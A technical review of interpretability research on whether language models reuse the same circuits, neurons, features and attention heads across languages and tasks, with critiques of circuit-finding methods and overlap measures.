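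The comparison of CPM and GPT-2 Small covers one task and one pair of models. CPM was the weaker model, ranking the correct name above all other words only 57.5 percent of the time. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) still describes shared structure in independently trained models as underexplored.

### When only one language marks the past tense

English changes most verbs in the past tense, while Chinese can leave the verb as it is. Zhang and colleagues used this difference to study what happens when two languages need some, but not all, of the same steps. Their prompts followed the pattern "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", where English needs "walked" and Chinese needs the same verb again. They tested 62 verbs on a small multilingual model, Qwen2-0.5B.

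Three heads in layer 21 copy the verb in both languages. Deleting them pushed the correct English verb down the model's ranking of possible next words by 142 places on average, and the Chinese verb by 202. Two heads in layer 19 favour past-tense verbs and are active mainly in English. Deleting them moved the Chinese verb up by about five places and barely moved the correct English verb, but it raised the English present-tense forms by 83 places, so these heads seem to suppress the wrong form.

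The last four MLP blocks showed the largest difference. Without them, the model ranked the English past form above the present form only 47 percent of the time, down from 97 percent and no better than guessing. The proportion of Chinese answers ranked first hardly changed, going from about 25 percent to 24 percent.

The Chinese task acts as a control. The late MLP blocks matter for the English ending but not for copying a Chinese verb, so the damage is not general. But the model was right in Chinese only a quarter of the time to begin with, so its accuracy had little room to fall. Zhang and colleagues also report no comparison with random heads for the copying result, so general damage could explain part of that result.

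The layer-19 heads also promote Chinese verbs with 了, a particle that often marks a completed action.

### Features that cross languages in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to carry a signal from one language into another in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which neither the name heads nor the copying heads had to do. Anthropic describes the question as whether there is a separate "French Claude" and "Chinese Claude" or a common core.

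The researchers worked with features instead of heads. They trained a second network to imitate the model's MLP blocks using 30 million units, called features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as a request for an opposite. They then traced which features influence the answer on a given prompt, and tested the resulting hypothesis by changing those features in the original model.

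Researchers asked a language model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the parts of the circuit that looked multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified circuits. The degree of sharing is therefore 74 percent by the first count and 37 percent by the second.

The interventions changed one part of the problem at a time:

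| Part replaced | Source of the new features | Result in all three languages |
|---|---|---|
| "Opposite of" | An English prompt asking for a synonym | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| "Small" | An English prompt about "hot" | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | Features that detect another language | The same answer in the new language |

Features from an English prompt also worked in a French or Chinese one. This is stronger evidence than any of the overlap counts, because the later parts of the circuit had to respond correctly to the new signal. However, the experiment set the synonym features to six times their normal strength, and their effect became dominant only at about four times. An intervention that strong could make the model use a pathway it doesn't normally use. The method also can't explain how attention heads choose which tokens to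 attend to, and the "opposite" features seem to act on "large" by influencing that choice.

To measure sharing more widely, Lindsey and colleagues collected paragraphs on many topics with French and Chinese translations and calculated the Jaccard index of the features active in each version. They used unrelated paragraphs in the same pair of languages as a baseline. Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while features in the middle layers were more often shared. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different scripts.

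English still has a special position. The multilingual features for "large" connect more directly to the English words than to the French or Chinese ones. But *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), which studied the same kind of feature in models trained with different proportions of English, found shared representations even when no language dominated.

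### An addition feature in academic citations

Lindsey and colleagues studied how the same model adds 36 and 59. One route estimates that the sum is near 92, while another computes its last digit, 5. The second route relies on a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, which is a single entry in a memorised addition table.

That feature was also active in text with no plus sign. In a table of astronomical measurements, it responded where a period starting at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes had to end at minute 45. It also responded in a table of costs that rise by a fixed amount, and in a citation of the journal *Polymer*, volume 36. The journal's publication year is 1959 plus the volume number, so volume 36 appeared in 1995.

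The researchers tested the feature's role in the citation by replacing it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which matches the last digit of 9 + 9 = 18. Four other features from the plain sums also appeared in the citation's circuit.

This is the kind of reuse that the double-addition networks lacked. Claude has to work out from the citation that it should add, find the two numbers, and pass them to the same table entry that handles 36 + 59. Lindsey and colleagues say that they don't know how the model does this. The features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering "9", but they also feed a multiplication step when the context requires one, as in another of their prompts, (4 + 5) × 3.

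They present such cases as existence proofs, and their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. One successful swap in one citation shows that Claude can reuse an addition feature in an unrelated context, but not how often it adds this way.

### Twenty-nine languages, and a signal that transfers

Two grammar studies from August 2026 repeated the language comparison on more languages and models. One compared circuits, and the other moved an intervention between languages.

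Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, prompted six models from five families for a verb's present-tense form after a given pronoun, in 29 languages. In 24 of these the verb changes to match the pronoun, in four it does not, and in English it changes only in forms such as "she speaks". For each language, the researchers patched each head's output from a prompt with one pronoun into a prompt with another, and recorded how far the patch restored the right ending. They then correlated the resulting maps of head effects between languages, within each model.

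The maps were clearly similar among languages that change the verb, and much less similar between those languages and the ones that don't. The English maps became more similar to those of the first group in exactly the cases where the English verb changes. Gidi and colleagues conclude that models share circuitry across languages that require the same grammatical operation.

The similarity among the 24 languages supports this, but their contrast with the others may have a simpler explanation. If the verb stays the same whatever the pronoun, patching has little to restore, and the map may be mostly noise. Two noisy maps correlate weakly whether or not the circuits match. This could also explain the English result, since English looks least like Spanish where its verb form doesn't change.

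Gidi and colleagues also found that heads among the top 20 in two languages divide their attention similarly, with an average similarity of about 0.93. They sorted attention into only three categories: the pronoun, the verb's dictionary form and everything else, which receives about 69 percent of the attention. If their measure is a cosine, even the average profiles for languages with and without agreement would have a similarity of 0.98. A score of 0.93 is therefore weak evidence of a shared role.

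Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, looked for a signal that works in more than one language. They studied 15 languages, four models with 1 to 3.4 billion weights, and three constructions, including the choice between "is" and "are" in "The man near the cabinet". For each construction and language, they trained a direction a in the residual stream so that

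b′ = b + (s·a − b·a)a

changes the model's answer. Here b is the activation for a sentence such as the one about the man, s is the activation for the same sentence with "men", and a has length 1. If b has a value of 0.2 along a and s has 0.9, the formula sets the value to 0.9 and leaves everything else in b alone. The researchers then applied the English direction to pairs of Italian sentences, to see whether it also switched "è" to "sono".

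Directions from one language controlled the same construction in other languages significantly better than they controlled the comparison cases, which included the other constructions and sentences with unrelated, ungrammatical endings. The effect also carried over to different endings that follow the same grammatical rule, which makes it less likely that the directions only matched translated words. Transfer was weaker between languages with less similar syntax at every sentence position tested. Belonging to the same language family had a less consistent effect.

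Boguraev and colleagues avoided learned features because, they note, such methods also find interpretable features in untrained models and give different features from one training run to the next. Their own method doesn't show whether the same heads produce a signal in two languages. Every component reads from the same residual stream, so a shared direction shows only that the languages use a common signal and that later parts of the model respond to it alike. Head maps like those of Gidi and colleagues could help, but neither study deleted the heads that matter for agreement in one language and then tested agreement in another, along with a task unrelated to grammar.

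## Six unrelated tasks: overlap without specificity

Several of the studies of reuse lack a comparison with an unrelated task. Without one, the 78 percent overlap between the Mary and colour circuits could reflect either a shared method or components that nearly every task needs, and so could the overlap between circuits for similar string operations. To separate the two explanations, Li and Subramani found circuits for six tasks, most of which have little in common, and measured how much a model's performance on each task dropped when they removed the circuit for another.

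### Six tasks and five models

| Task | What the model has to do | What changes in the corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Complete "Compute: 47 + 63 =" | The numbers |
| Boolean logic | Complete "Evaluate: true and (false or true) =" | One value or operator, so that the answer flips |
| Mary task | Name the person who receives the object | The two names swap places |
| Colour questions | Read a list of coloured objects, then choose the colour of one from options A to D | The order of the options |
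| ARC Easy | Choose the answer to an easier school science question | The order of the options |
| ARC Challenge | Choose the answer to a harder school science question | The order of the options |

The models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without further training to follow instructions, and Qwen3 4B. All five got the Mary task right every time but scored only 57 to 88 percent on Boolean logic, where guessing would score about 50.

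Some of these tasks are related. The two ARC sets come from the same collection of exam questions, and three of the tasks require a letter as the answer. In those three, the corrupted prompt keeps the question and only reorders the options, so the search mainly captures how the model chooses a letter and much less how it retrieves the scientific knowledge. The claim about unrelated tasks therefore depends on pairs such as addition and ARC.

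### How EAP-IG and RelP score a component

Both circuit-finding methods use gradients to estimate how patching a component would change the log-probability of the correct answer. The basic estimate multiplies the difference in the component's activation between the two prompts by the gradient, which is how fast the log-probability changes when the activation moves slightly. One backward pass gives the gradients for all components.

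An effect estimated from a single slope can be badly wrong. Suppose the score equals a component's activation up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that, and the activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching in the corrupted value would lower the score from 1 to 0, but the slope at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero.

EAP-IG, short for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, avoids this by averaging the slope over several points between the two prompts. If x is the clean prompt, x′ the corrupted one, and z and z′ the embeddings of their tokens, component c gets the score

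(a(x′) − a(x)) · (1/m) Σ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)) / ∂a, summed over k = 0 to m − 1

where a is the component's activation and L is the log-probability of the correct answer. Li and Subramani use m = 5. In the example, if the activation rises in step with the embeddings, the five points are 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4. The slope is 1 at the first two and 0 at the rest, so the average is 0.4 and the estimated effect is −3 × 0.4 = −1.2, which is close to the true −1.

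RelP (relevance patching) keeps the product but calculates the slope differently. On the backward pass, it treats attention weights and normalisation scale factors as constants. For a nonlinear unit, it uses the ratio of output to input, so a unit that turns 4 into 3 gets a slope of 0.75 whatever its real slope is there. Where an MLP block multiplies two signals, RelP gives each half the credit.

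RelP holds the attention weights constant, which probably matters for the Mary task. The inhibition heads work mainly by changing where the mover heads attend. RelP leaves that effect out of a head's score, while EAP-IG includes it.

### Which units recur across examples

Li and Subramani scored every unit on 1,000 examples of each task and kept the top 10 percent of units for each example. A task's circuit consists of the units kept for at least half of the examples. They ran the procedure twice, once with heads and MLP blocks as the units and once with individual MLP neurons.

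They call a circuit consistent if the same units matter from one example to the next. Their measure, reuse, is the share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task circuit, averaged over examples. Suppose four examples have the circuits {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 2, 5} and {1, 3, 6}. Units 1, 2 and 3 each appear in at least two, so they form the task circuit. It contains all of the first circuit and two thirds of each of the others, so reuse is 75 percent.

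| Units | Method | Median reuse | Specificity gap, zero ablation | Specificity gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

If each example used a random tenth of the model, almost no unit would appear in half of the examples, and reuse would be about zero. Reuse in component circuits is far higher. Under EAP-IG, components that appear in all 1,000 circuits make up 38.5 percent of an average example's circuit. Neuron circuits show very little reuse, and it falls to practically zero if a neuron has to appear in 85 percent of examples.

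A model can reuse few neurons across problems without solving each one in a new way. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and a unit that narrow would matter for only about one sum in fifty. If Llama's neurons are nearly as selective, it would use different neurons for different sums even if it had one stable method for addition.

### Removing another task's circuit

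The last two columns of the table give the specificity gap. Let Δ(A, B) be the number of accuracy points that task A loses when the researchers ablate task B's circuit. Then

gap(A) = Δ(A, A) − (1/5) Σ Δ(A, B), summed over the five other tasks B

Removing an unrelated task's component circuit damages performance on a task about as much as removing the task's own. With neuron circuits, removing the task's own circuit lowers performance by 27 to 29 points more than removing another task's.

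The gap for a single task is weak evidence of whether its circuit spares other tasks. If the ARC circuit lowered scores on both ARC and addition by 40 points, and every other circuit lowered the ARC score by 10, the gap for ARC would be 30 even though its circuit harmed addition just as much. The average gap over all six tasks avoids this problem because it equals the mean damage from matching pairs of circuit and task minus the mean damage from mismatched pairs, whether the comparison is between circuits on the same task or between tasks under the same circuit.

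The averages hide large differences between models and tasks. The average gap of 5.4 points for RelP components comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, which have gaps of 13.1 and 13.7 points, while the other three models' gaps lie between −1.0 and 1.1. Neuron circuits are generally specific, but the Mary circuit is an exception, since removing it leaves the model's accuracy on the Mary task unchanged.

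Among the component circuits, only the one for addition has components that matter mainly to its own task. Li and Subramani split each pair of circuits into shared components and those exclusive to one circuit, then ablated each set separately. For this test they used a stricter rule, counting a component only if it appeared in every example. Ablating the shared components caused the largest loss on every task but one. Ablating the components exclusive to the addition circuit removed 95 percent of the accuracy on addition and an average of 25 percent on the other tasks. For the other five circuits, ablating the exclusive components reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on their own, or more.

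They suspect that these exclusive components are either noise from the scoring or important but unable to support the task alone. Addition may differ because it needs specialised computation late in the model. When they kept only the top 1 percent of components in the two Gemma models, the addition circuit lay mostly in the last few layers, unlike the circuits for the other tasks.

### Why component circuits look alike

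In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belong to all six EAP-IG circuits, and 14 of them are MLP blocks, even though MLP blocks make up only about 4 percent of the model's components. But an MLP block is much larger than an attention head. Each MLP block in Gemma 2 2B contains 9,216 neurons, and a method that scores whole blocks adds up the contributions of all of them.

The effect is extreme in Gemma 2 2B, which has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks. The top 10 percent is 24 components, and under EAP-IG nearly all of them are MLP blocks. If two circuits each contain 24 of the 26 MLP blocks, they must share at least 22, which gives a Jaccard index of at least 0.85 even if the tasks have nothing in common. In the two Gemma models, the measured overlap between pairs of tasks ranges from 0.62 to 1.00. The circuits for Boolean logic and the Mary task are identical.

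Deleting such a circuit removes most of the model's MLP blocks, so performance on nearly any task should collapse whichever circuit the researchers delete. The near-zero gap for EAP-IG components is real, but specificity would be hard to detect with circuits this large. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1 percent of components (3 in Gemma and 12 in Qwen), the addition circuit was specific in most models.

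The large share of MLP blocks also weakens their test of necessity. For addition in Llama 3.2 3B, the circuit contains all 28 MLP blocks, so none remain for the matched random control. Part of the extra damage they attribute to the circuit must therefore come from removing MLP blocks, which the control leaves in place.

At the level of neurons, the circuits for different tasks overlap very little. The highest index for any pair is 0.19, except for the two ARC tasks, which have 0.35 to 0.56. Two tasks can therefore depend on the same MLP block but on different neurons within it. Li and Subramani also point to superposition, the idea that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so several unrelated features have to share a component.

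### What this means for counts of attention heads

MLP blocks can't have inflated the 78 percent overlap between the Mary and colour circuits, because the study that found it tested only heads. The Mary circuit also shared far fewer heads with the circuits for the less related tasks in that study and for the counting tasks in the sequence-continuation study.

Li and Subramani report overlap for all components together, but their counts for Llama 3.2 3B allow an estimate for heads alone. The Mary circuit has 39 heads and 21 MLP blocks and shares an average of 28 components with each of the other five circuits. About 15 to 18 of the shared components must be MLP blocks, given how many each circuit contains and the 14 that all six have in common. That leaves 10 to 13 shared heads, a Jaccard index of about 0.15 to 0.20, compared with about 0.03 for random sets of heads.

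Unrelated tasks therefore share more heads than chance predicts, but far fewer than the Mary and colour tasks do. This estimate comes from a different model and method, so it can't be used to correct the 78 percent overlap directly. It does suggest that most of that overlap reflects what the Mary and colour tasks have in common, and that a smaller part would appear between almost any two tasks.

The three heads that appear in all six Llama circuits show what that smaller part might be. One is an attention sink, a head that puts most of its attention on the marker at the start of the text and so probably retrieves little. Another, head 18 in layer 15, attends to whatever the task is about, putting 47 percent of its attention on the names in the Mary task, 47 percent on the truth values in Boolean logic, and 34 percent on the digits in addition. A researcher who looked only at the Mary task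 could easily mistake it for a head specialised for names. The third divides its attention between the start marker and the prompt, where it favours the answer letters in the multiple-choice tasks.

This case study is small, with 16 prompts per task, and attention patterns don't show what a head does with the tokens it attends to. It is still a good reason to include an unrelated task even when a study counts only heads.

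### One task, two methods, different circuits

EAP-IG and RelP scores for the same example have an average rank correlation of only 0.36. The two methods' task circuits agree even less than this suggests. For the same model and task, their component circuits have a Jaccard index of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks average 0.56. Grouping circuits by overlap alone would therefore sort them by method instead of by task.

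EAP-IG selects many more MLP blocks than RelP, especially in Gemma, and more components from the early layers. RelP selects more heads and more components from the later layers. In Gemma 2 2B, heads make up 5 percent of the EAP-IG circuit for the Mary task and 81 percent of the RelP circuit.

A method that tends to select the same parts of a network in any task will find circuits that overlap more between tasks. Circuits found by different methods overlap less, because each method tends to select different parts. An index of 0.56 therefore partly reflects what the two tasks share and partly what EAP-IG tends to select in any task. It can't safely be compared with a figure from path patching. The useful comparison is between related and unrelated tasks under one method. In that comparison, the ARC pair stands out for both methods, with component overlap of 0.76 to 0.96 in every model.

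The results for neuron circuits are more sensible. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlap by 0.16, while circuits for different tasks overlap by at most 0.12 on average in any model. But 0.16 is still low, and if two reasonable methods select mostly different neurons for addition, neither set can be treated as the addition circuit. The contrast between components and neurons appears under both methods and both kinds of ablation, so it is much better supported than any particular circuit.

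### Circuits made of sparse features

One could respond that heads, blocks and neurons are all the wrong units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations, and its features are much like those traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments on Gemma 2 2B using published autoencoders with about 16,000 features per layer.

Feature circuits behaved much like neuron circuits. Average reuse was 17.3 percent for features, compared with 9.4 percent for neurons in the same model and at least 91 percent for components on every task. Most of the difference between features and neurons came from addition, where reuse was 41 percent for features and 4 percent for neurons. The average specificity gap was 28.3 percent of baseline accuracy for features and 29.7 percent for neurons. Feature circuits used about a tenth as many units. Longer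 feature lists, with about 65,000 features per layer, did not make the circuits more consistent on the three tasks tested.

The Mary task shows how a rule based on recurrence can go wrong. Ablating the 256 features that appear in at least half of the examples left the model's accuracy at 100 percent. Yet ablating each example's own top 10 percent of features made the correct name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary across examples.

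The difference may explain why heads are more consistent than features. A mover head copies whichever name the earlier heads point it to, so the same head matters for Mary, Robert and Jack. But a feature that represents a particular name matters only when that name appears.

### General-purpose machinery as reuse

So far, low specificity has counted against a circuit, but Li and Subramani also consider the opposite interpretation, that training may push models towards common operations because these serve many behaviours. On this view, the components that all six tasks share show real reuse and are worth studying for their own sake. Their example is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. This ability probably depends on applying the same retrieval operations to new material.

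The heads give this interpretation some support. If head 18 in layer 15 finds the relevant tokens whatever the subject, it works like a general lookup function for both names and digits. Naming the circuit after any one task would then be misleading, because the head is part of a method the model uses across tasks.

The case is weaker for MLP blocks, which make up most of the shared core. A block is meaningfully reused only if it does the same work for each task, and the neuron circuits suggest that different tasks mostly use different neurons. But these circuits include only the neurons that recur across examples, around 4 percent of the neurons that matter for a typical example. Tasks could share many of the others, and the overlap figures would not show it. Li and Subramani leave the analysis of the blocks to future work.

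### Grammar tasks and reasoning tasks

Comparing six tasks can't show whether overlap follows a larger grouping of tasks. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, tested a grouping from neuroscience. Some neuroscientists hold that one set of brain regions handles the form of language, including grammar and word meaning, while other regions handle reasoning and world knowledge.

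They chose five formal and five functional tasks. The formal tasks covered verb agreement, gendered pronouns, the choice between "ever" and "never", category membership (a rose is a flower), and plurals of invented words. The functional tasks were the Mary task, the colour task, greater-than, capital cities, and remembering which object is in which box. They used EAP-IG to score the connections between components in five models with 2 to 8 billion weights. For each task, they kept the smallest set of top-scoring connections that recovered at least 85 percent of the model's performance.

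Circuits contained between 0.7 and 3 percent of the connections, and the median overlap between tasks was 0.11. Random circuits of 3 percent would overlap by about 0.015, so nearly all the overlaps were above chance. But the overlaps did not follow the formal and functional grouping. The median was 0.15 between two formal tasks and 0.11 between a formal and a functional one. Overlap was much higher for some tasks, at 0.43 between naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country, and 0.27 on average among the Mary, colour and box tasks. The Mary and colour circuits are therefore unusually similar in newer models too, although these figures measure overlap in connections and can't be compared with the 0.78 for heads.

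Hanna and colleagues also found every MLP block in every circuit, and called this the MLP backbone. Most of the connections shared by all circuits ran between MLP blocks. When they removed this common part, the circuits shrank to half their size or less, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. These figures are hard to reconcile if the removed part consisted only of connections found in every circuit, because two circuits that shared at least half of their connections would have an overlap of at least a third.

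Their component circuits also overlapped little, although they used EAP-IG, the method that gave an average overlap of 0.56 in the study of six tasks. Circuit size and model size probably explain much of the difference. Their circuits contained about a quarter of each model's components. In Llama 3 8B, which has 1,024 heads and 32 MLP blocks, that is roughly 260 components, so MLP blocks could make up at most an eighth of a circuit. In Gemma 2 2B, a top-10-percent circuit has 24 components, and almost all of them were MLP blocks.

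The circuit for a functional task written in English might contain the grammar circuit, since the model has to read the question. Two added tasks tested this, one doing arithmetic in symbols and the other repeating the last of four random tokens. Their circuits overlapped with the formal circuits by 0.09 on average, about the same as for tasks written in sentences, so reading English explains little of the overlap.

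The grouping appeared when they ran one task's circuit on another. The median cross-task faithfulness was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 and 0.05 in the two mixed directions. When they grouped the tasks by which circuits could perform them, the five formal tasks formed their own cluster. The separation was clearer for circuits made of components or smaller units than for circuits made of connections.

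A circuit that recovers 11 percent of another task's performance does not usefully perform that task, so we can't say the formal tasks share a grammar module. Even so, the results illustrate how overlap can miss a relationship between tasks. Hanna and colleagues prefer cross-task faithfulness because it gives more weight to the units that matter most, while overlap counts all connections equally. A circuit could also score well on faithfulness by leaving out parts that work against the answer, as the original Mary circuit did when both names occurred twice.

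### Neurons shared within a domain

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, also started from the organisation of the brain, but used more tasks and much larger models. They tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion weights, on 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), reasoning about physical objects, and reasoning about people.

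They scored MLP neurons with attribution patching, the single-slope estimate that EAP-IG refines, and selected the top 0.1 percent for each task (1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model). They then ablated one task's neurons and measured accuracy on every other task. The accuracy losses below are in percentage points, and the two overlap columns are Jaccard indices as percentages.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
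|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Over all pairs of tasks, the overlap index was 12.9 percent within domains and 3.0 percent between them. For two circuits of equal size, this means sharing about 23 percent of their neurons within a domain and about 6 percent between domains. Random selection would give about 0.1 percent. Ablation losses were 25.9 points within domains and 2.5 between them.

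Neurons that matter for one task also matter for similar tasks and have little effect on dissimilar ones. Reuse among related tasks should produce this pattern, but counting whole MLP blocks does not reveal it. The pattern also fits Li and Subramani's finding that neuron circuits are specific, because their only closely related pair of tasks was also the only pair whose neurons overlapped much.

The ablation method makes the losses look larger. Han and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its value on a version of the prompt that has a different answer. For a sentence about keys, they used the values from a sentence about one key, which pushes the model towards "is". In Qwen2.5 32B, ablating another language task's neurons this way caused a loss of 19.6 points. Setting the same neurons to zero caused a loss of 8.5 points, and setting them to their average caused a loss of 6.2.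 Under all three methods, the loss was larger within a domain than outside it. But the model kept most of its accuracy without the neurons, so other parts of the network must also support these tasks.

The result also depends on how many neurons count as part of a circuit. Overlap within domains is 5.4 times the overlap between domains for the highest-scoring 0.05 percent of neurons, but only 1.4 times for the highest-scoring 5 percent.

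Some of the sharing may come from the wording of the prompts. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two solved examples, and tasks in the same domain share vocabulary. Han and colleagues ran the analysis on GPT-2, which has learned many of the words but can't do the reasoning tasks, and found only a division between language and everything else. That is weak evidence against a wording effect, because scores from a model that fails a task are likely to be noisy. They also report that overlap carries information beyond prompt similarity. The link between arithmetic and code is more persuasive evidence, since sums and short Python programs look very different but share many more neurons than sums and physical reasoning do.

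Their comparison with the brain goes further than the data support. They assigned tasks to domains according to the brain network they expected each task to engage, and acknowledge that many of the tasks have not been tested in people. When they grouped the tasks by overlap, the groups closely matched the four domains, but they had set the procedure to produce four groups. The data support a division of neurons by kind of task, but don't establish whether four is the right number of groups.

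Han and colleagues found that language tasks share neurons, while Hanna and colleagues found no special overlap among formal tasks, even with neurons as the units. But Han and colleagues define neurons as the units inside MLP blocks, while Hanna and colleagues define them as the separate numbers that each head or block adds to the residual stream, which are closer to the units in the string experiments. Han and colleagues' language tasks are also more alike, since three of the eight test whether a noun agrees with words such as "this" and "these". Unlike Li and Subramani, Han and colleagues added up each neuron's score over all examples, so a neuron that matters a lot on a few sums can enter the circuit for addition. Their results therefore don't show that the same neurons work on every example of a task.

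## What a shared attention head does when the task changes

When the circuits for two tasks share an attention head, the head may do a different job in each. Li and Subramani found that head 15.18 of Llama 3.2 3B attends to names in one task and digits in another. This doesn't establish what the head writes into the residual stream in each task.

An attention head's weights don't change after training, so strictly speaking it computes the same function in every task, and only its input changes. The useful question is whether one short description, such as "copies the word it attends to", fits the head in every task that uses it.

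Early evidence suggested that about 90 percent of the attention heads in GPT-2 Small do at least two jobs. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined the ten sparse features most closely tied to each of the model's 144 heads, and found that all ten were closely related for only 14 heads. Head 10.2, for example, copies digits and also helps to predict the encoded strings of letters and digits at the end of some web addresses. Ablating it hurt both behaviours more than ablating any other head in its layer. The 90 percent figure may be too high, because features that look unrelated can still come from one operation.

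### Heads that name the task

A user can give a language model a task through an instruction prompt, which describes the task ("The capital city of Japan is"), or an example prompt, which only illustrates it ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on antonyms can differ by a factor of four between prompts. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model uses the same heads for both kinds of prompt. They studied 13 models and 17 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, a product's maker or a word's opposite. Most of their reported results are for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

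Yang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the output of single heads. On the prompt about Japan, the words closest to the output of head 16.25 were "cities", "towns" and the Chinese word for city. Its output therefore corresponds to the kind of answer required, not the answer itself. They call heads like this lexical task heads. Retrieval heads have outputs that decode to the answer, here "Tokyo".

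To identify lexical task heads, the researchers wrote a list of descriptive words for each task, such as "city" and "capital". A head passes the test on a prompt if at least one of the ten words closest to its output is on the list. It counts as a lexical task head for a prompting style if it passes on at least 10 percent of the prompts in that style. For the comparison between styles, they used only prompts that the model answered correctly. Retrieval heads must meet the same thresholds, with the correct answer in place of the list.

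These thresholds are loose, but a head is unlikely to meet them by chance. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so ten random tokens would include one from a list of 15 about 0.1 percent of the time. A more realistic problem is that a head could meet them by repeating words from the prompt, since "capital" and "city" both appear in the instruction.

On average, 73 percent of a task's lexical task heads appeared with both prompting styles. Repetition can't explain this overlap, because the example prompt never mentions cities. The shared word list guarantees that the heads found with each style write similar words, but not that they are the same heads.

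Yang and colleagues also tested whether the heads' outputs are interchangeable between prompts that give instructions and prompts that give examples. They averaged each lexical task head's output over many prompts in one style, which removes most of what is specific to one country. They then scaled this average by various amounts and inserted it into a bare prompt, "Japan:", which contains no task. Accuracy rose by similar amounts whichever style the average came from. Depending on the task, the intervention recovered between 10 and 90 percent of performance, so in some tasks these heads supply only a small part of what the model needs.

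In a programming test, moderately amplifying the heads that write "Python" made the model switch from JavaScript to Python 90 percent of the time, but stronger amplification made it repeat the word "Python" instead of writing code.

### A different kind of head gives a different answer

In an earlier study, *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) found much less sharing between instructions and examples. They studied function vectors, which are sums of head outputs that make a model perform a task when added to its residual stream.

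To find the heads that contribute to a function vector, researchers first record each head's average output on prompts that the model answers correctly. They then run the model on prompts that give no useful information about the task, such as prompts whose examples have shuffled answers. They insert one head's average output into these runs and measure how much it raises the probability of the correct answer.

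Davidson and colleagues selected the top 20 heads for each prompting style. In the Llama 3.1 8B models, the two sets shared only four heads. Two random sets of 20 from 1,024 heads would share about 0.4 on average, so the overlap is well above chance, but the Jaccard index is only 0.11. In the Llama 3.2 3B models, the two sets shared seven heads. The shared heads tended to be in later layers, and their outputs under the two styles became more similar with depth.

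The two studies are compatible because they selected different heads. Yang and colleagues compared their lexical task heads with the top 20 function-vector heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found little overlap. The model seems to represent a task in at least two ways, one common to instructions and examples and one that depends more on how the user asks. A single figure for how much instructions and examples share would not distinguish the two.

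### One head, several words

Similar tasks, such as different kinds of factual recall, shared a large portion of their lexical task heads, while unrelated tasks, such as translation and factual recall, often used distinct sets. Some of this overlap follows from how lexical task heads are defined. The word lists for finding a park's country and a landmark's country are nearly identical, so a head that writes "country" in both tasks counts as a lexical task head for both.

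The lists don't explain why tasks with different words also share heads. Head 16.25 writes "cities" when the task is to name a capital, "companies" when it is to name a product's maker and "countries" when it is to name a park's location. Other heads show the same flexibility:

| Head in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Task | Words closest to the output |
|---|---|---|
| 16.25 | Country to capital | cities, towns |
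| 16.25 | Product to maker | companies, firms |
| 13.22 | Word to its opposite | opposite, reverse |
| 13.22 | Singular to plural | multiple |
| 24.3 | English to French | French, France |
| 24.3 | English to German | German, Germany |

Yang and colleagues conclude that a head used by several tasks may not function the same way in each. Their control experiment partly supports this. Inserting the heads' average output from prompts about Japan's currency did not help the model name capitals the way output from capital prompts did. Although the tasks share some heads, those heads carry different signals in each task.

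A head can produce different outputs on different tasks while performing the same function, just as a calculator's plus key gives 5 for one pair of numbers and 9 for another. Head 16.25 might have one general job, writing the category that the answer belongs to, and head 24.3 might write the target language of a translation. If so, the currency signal should fail on capitals because it would specify the wrong category. Researchers could test this description by using it to predict what head 16.25 writes on a new task before looking at its output.

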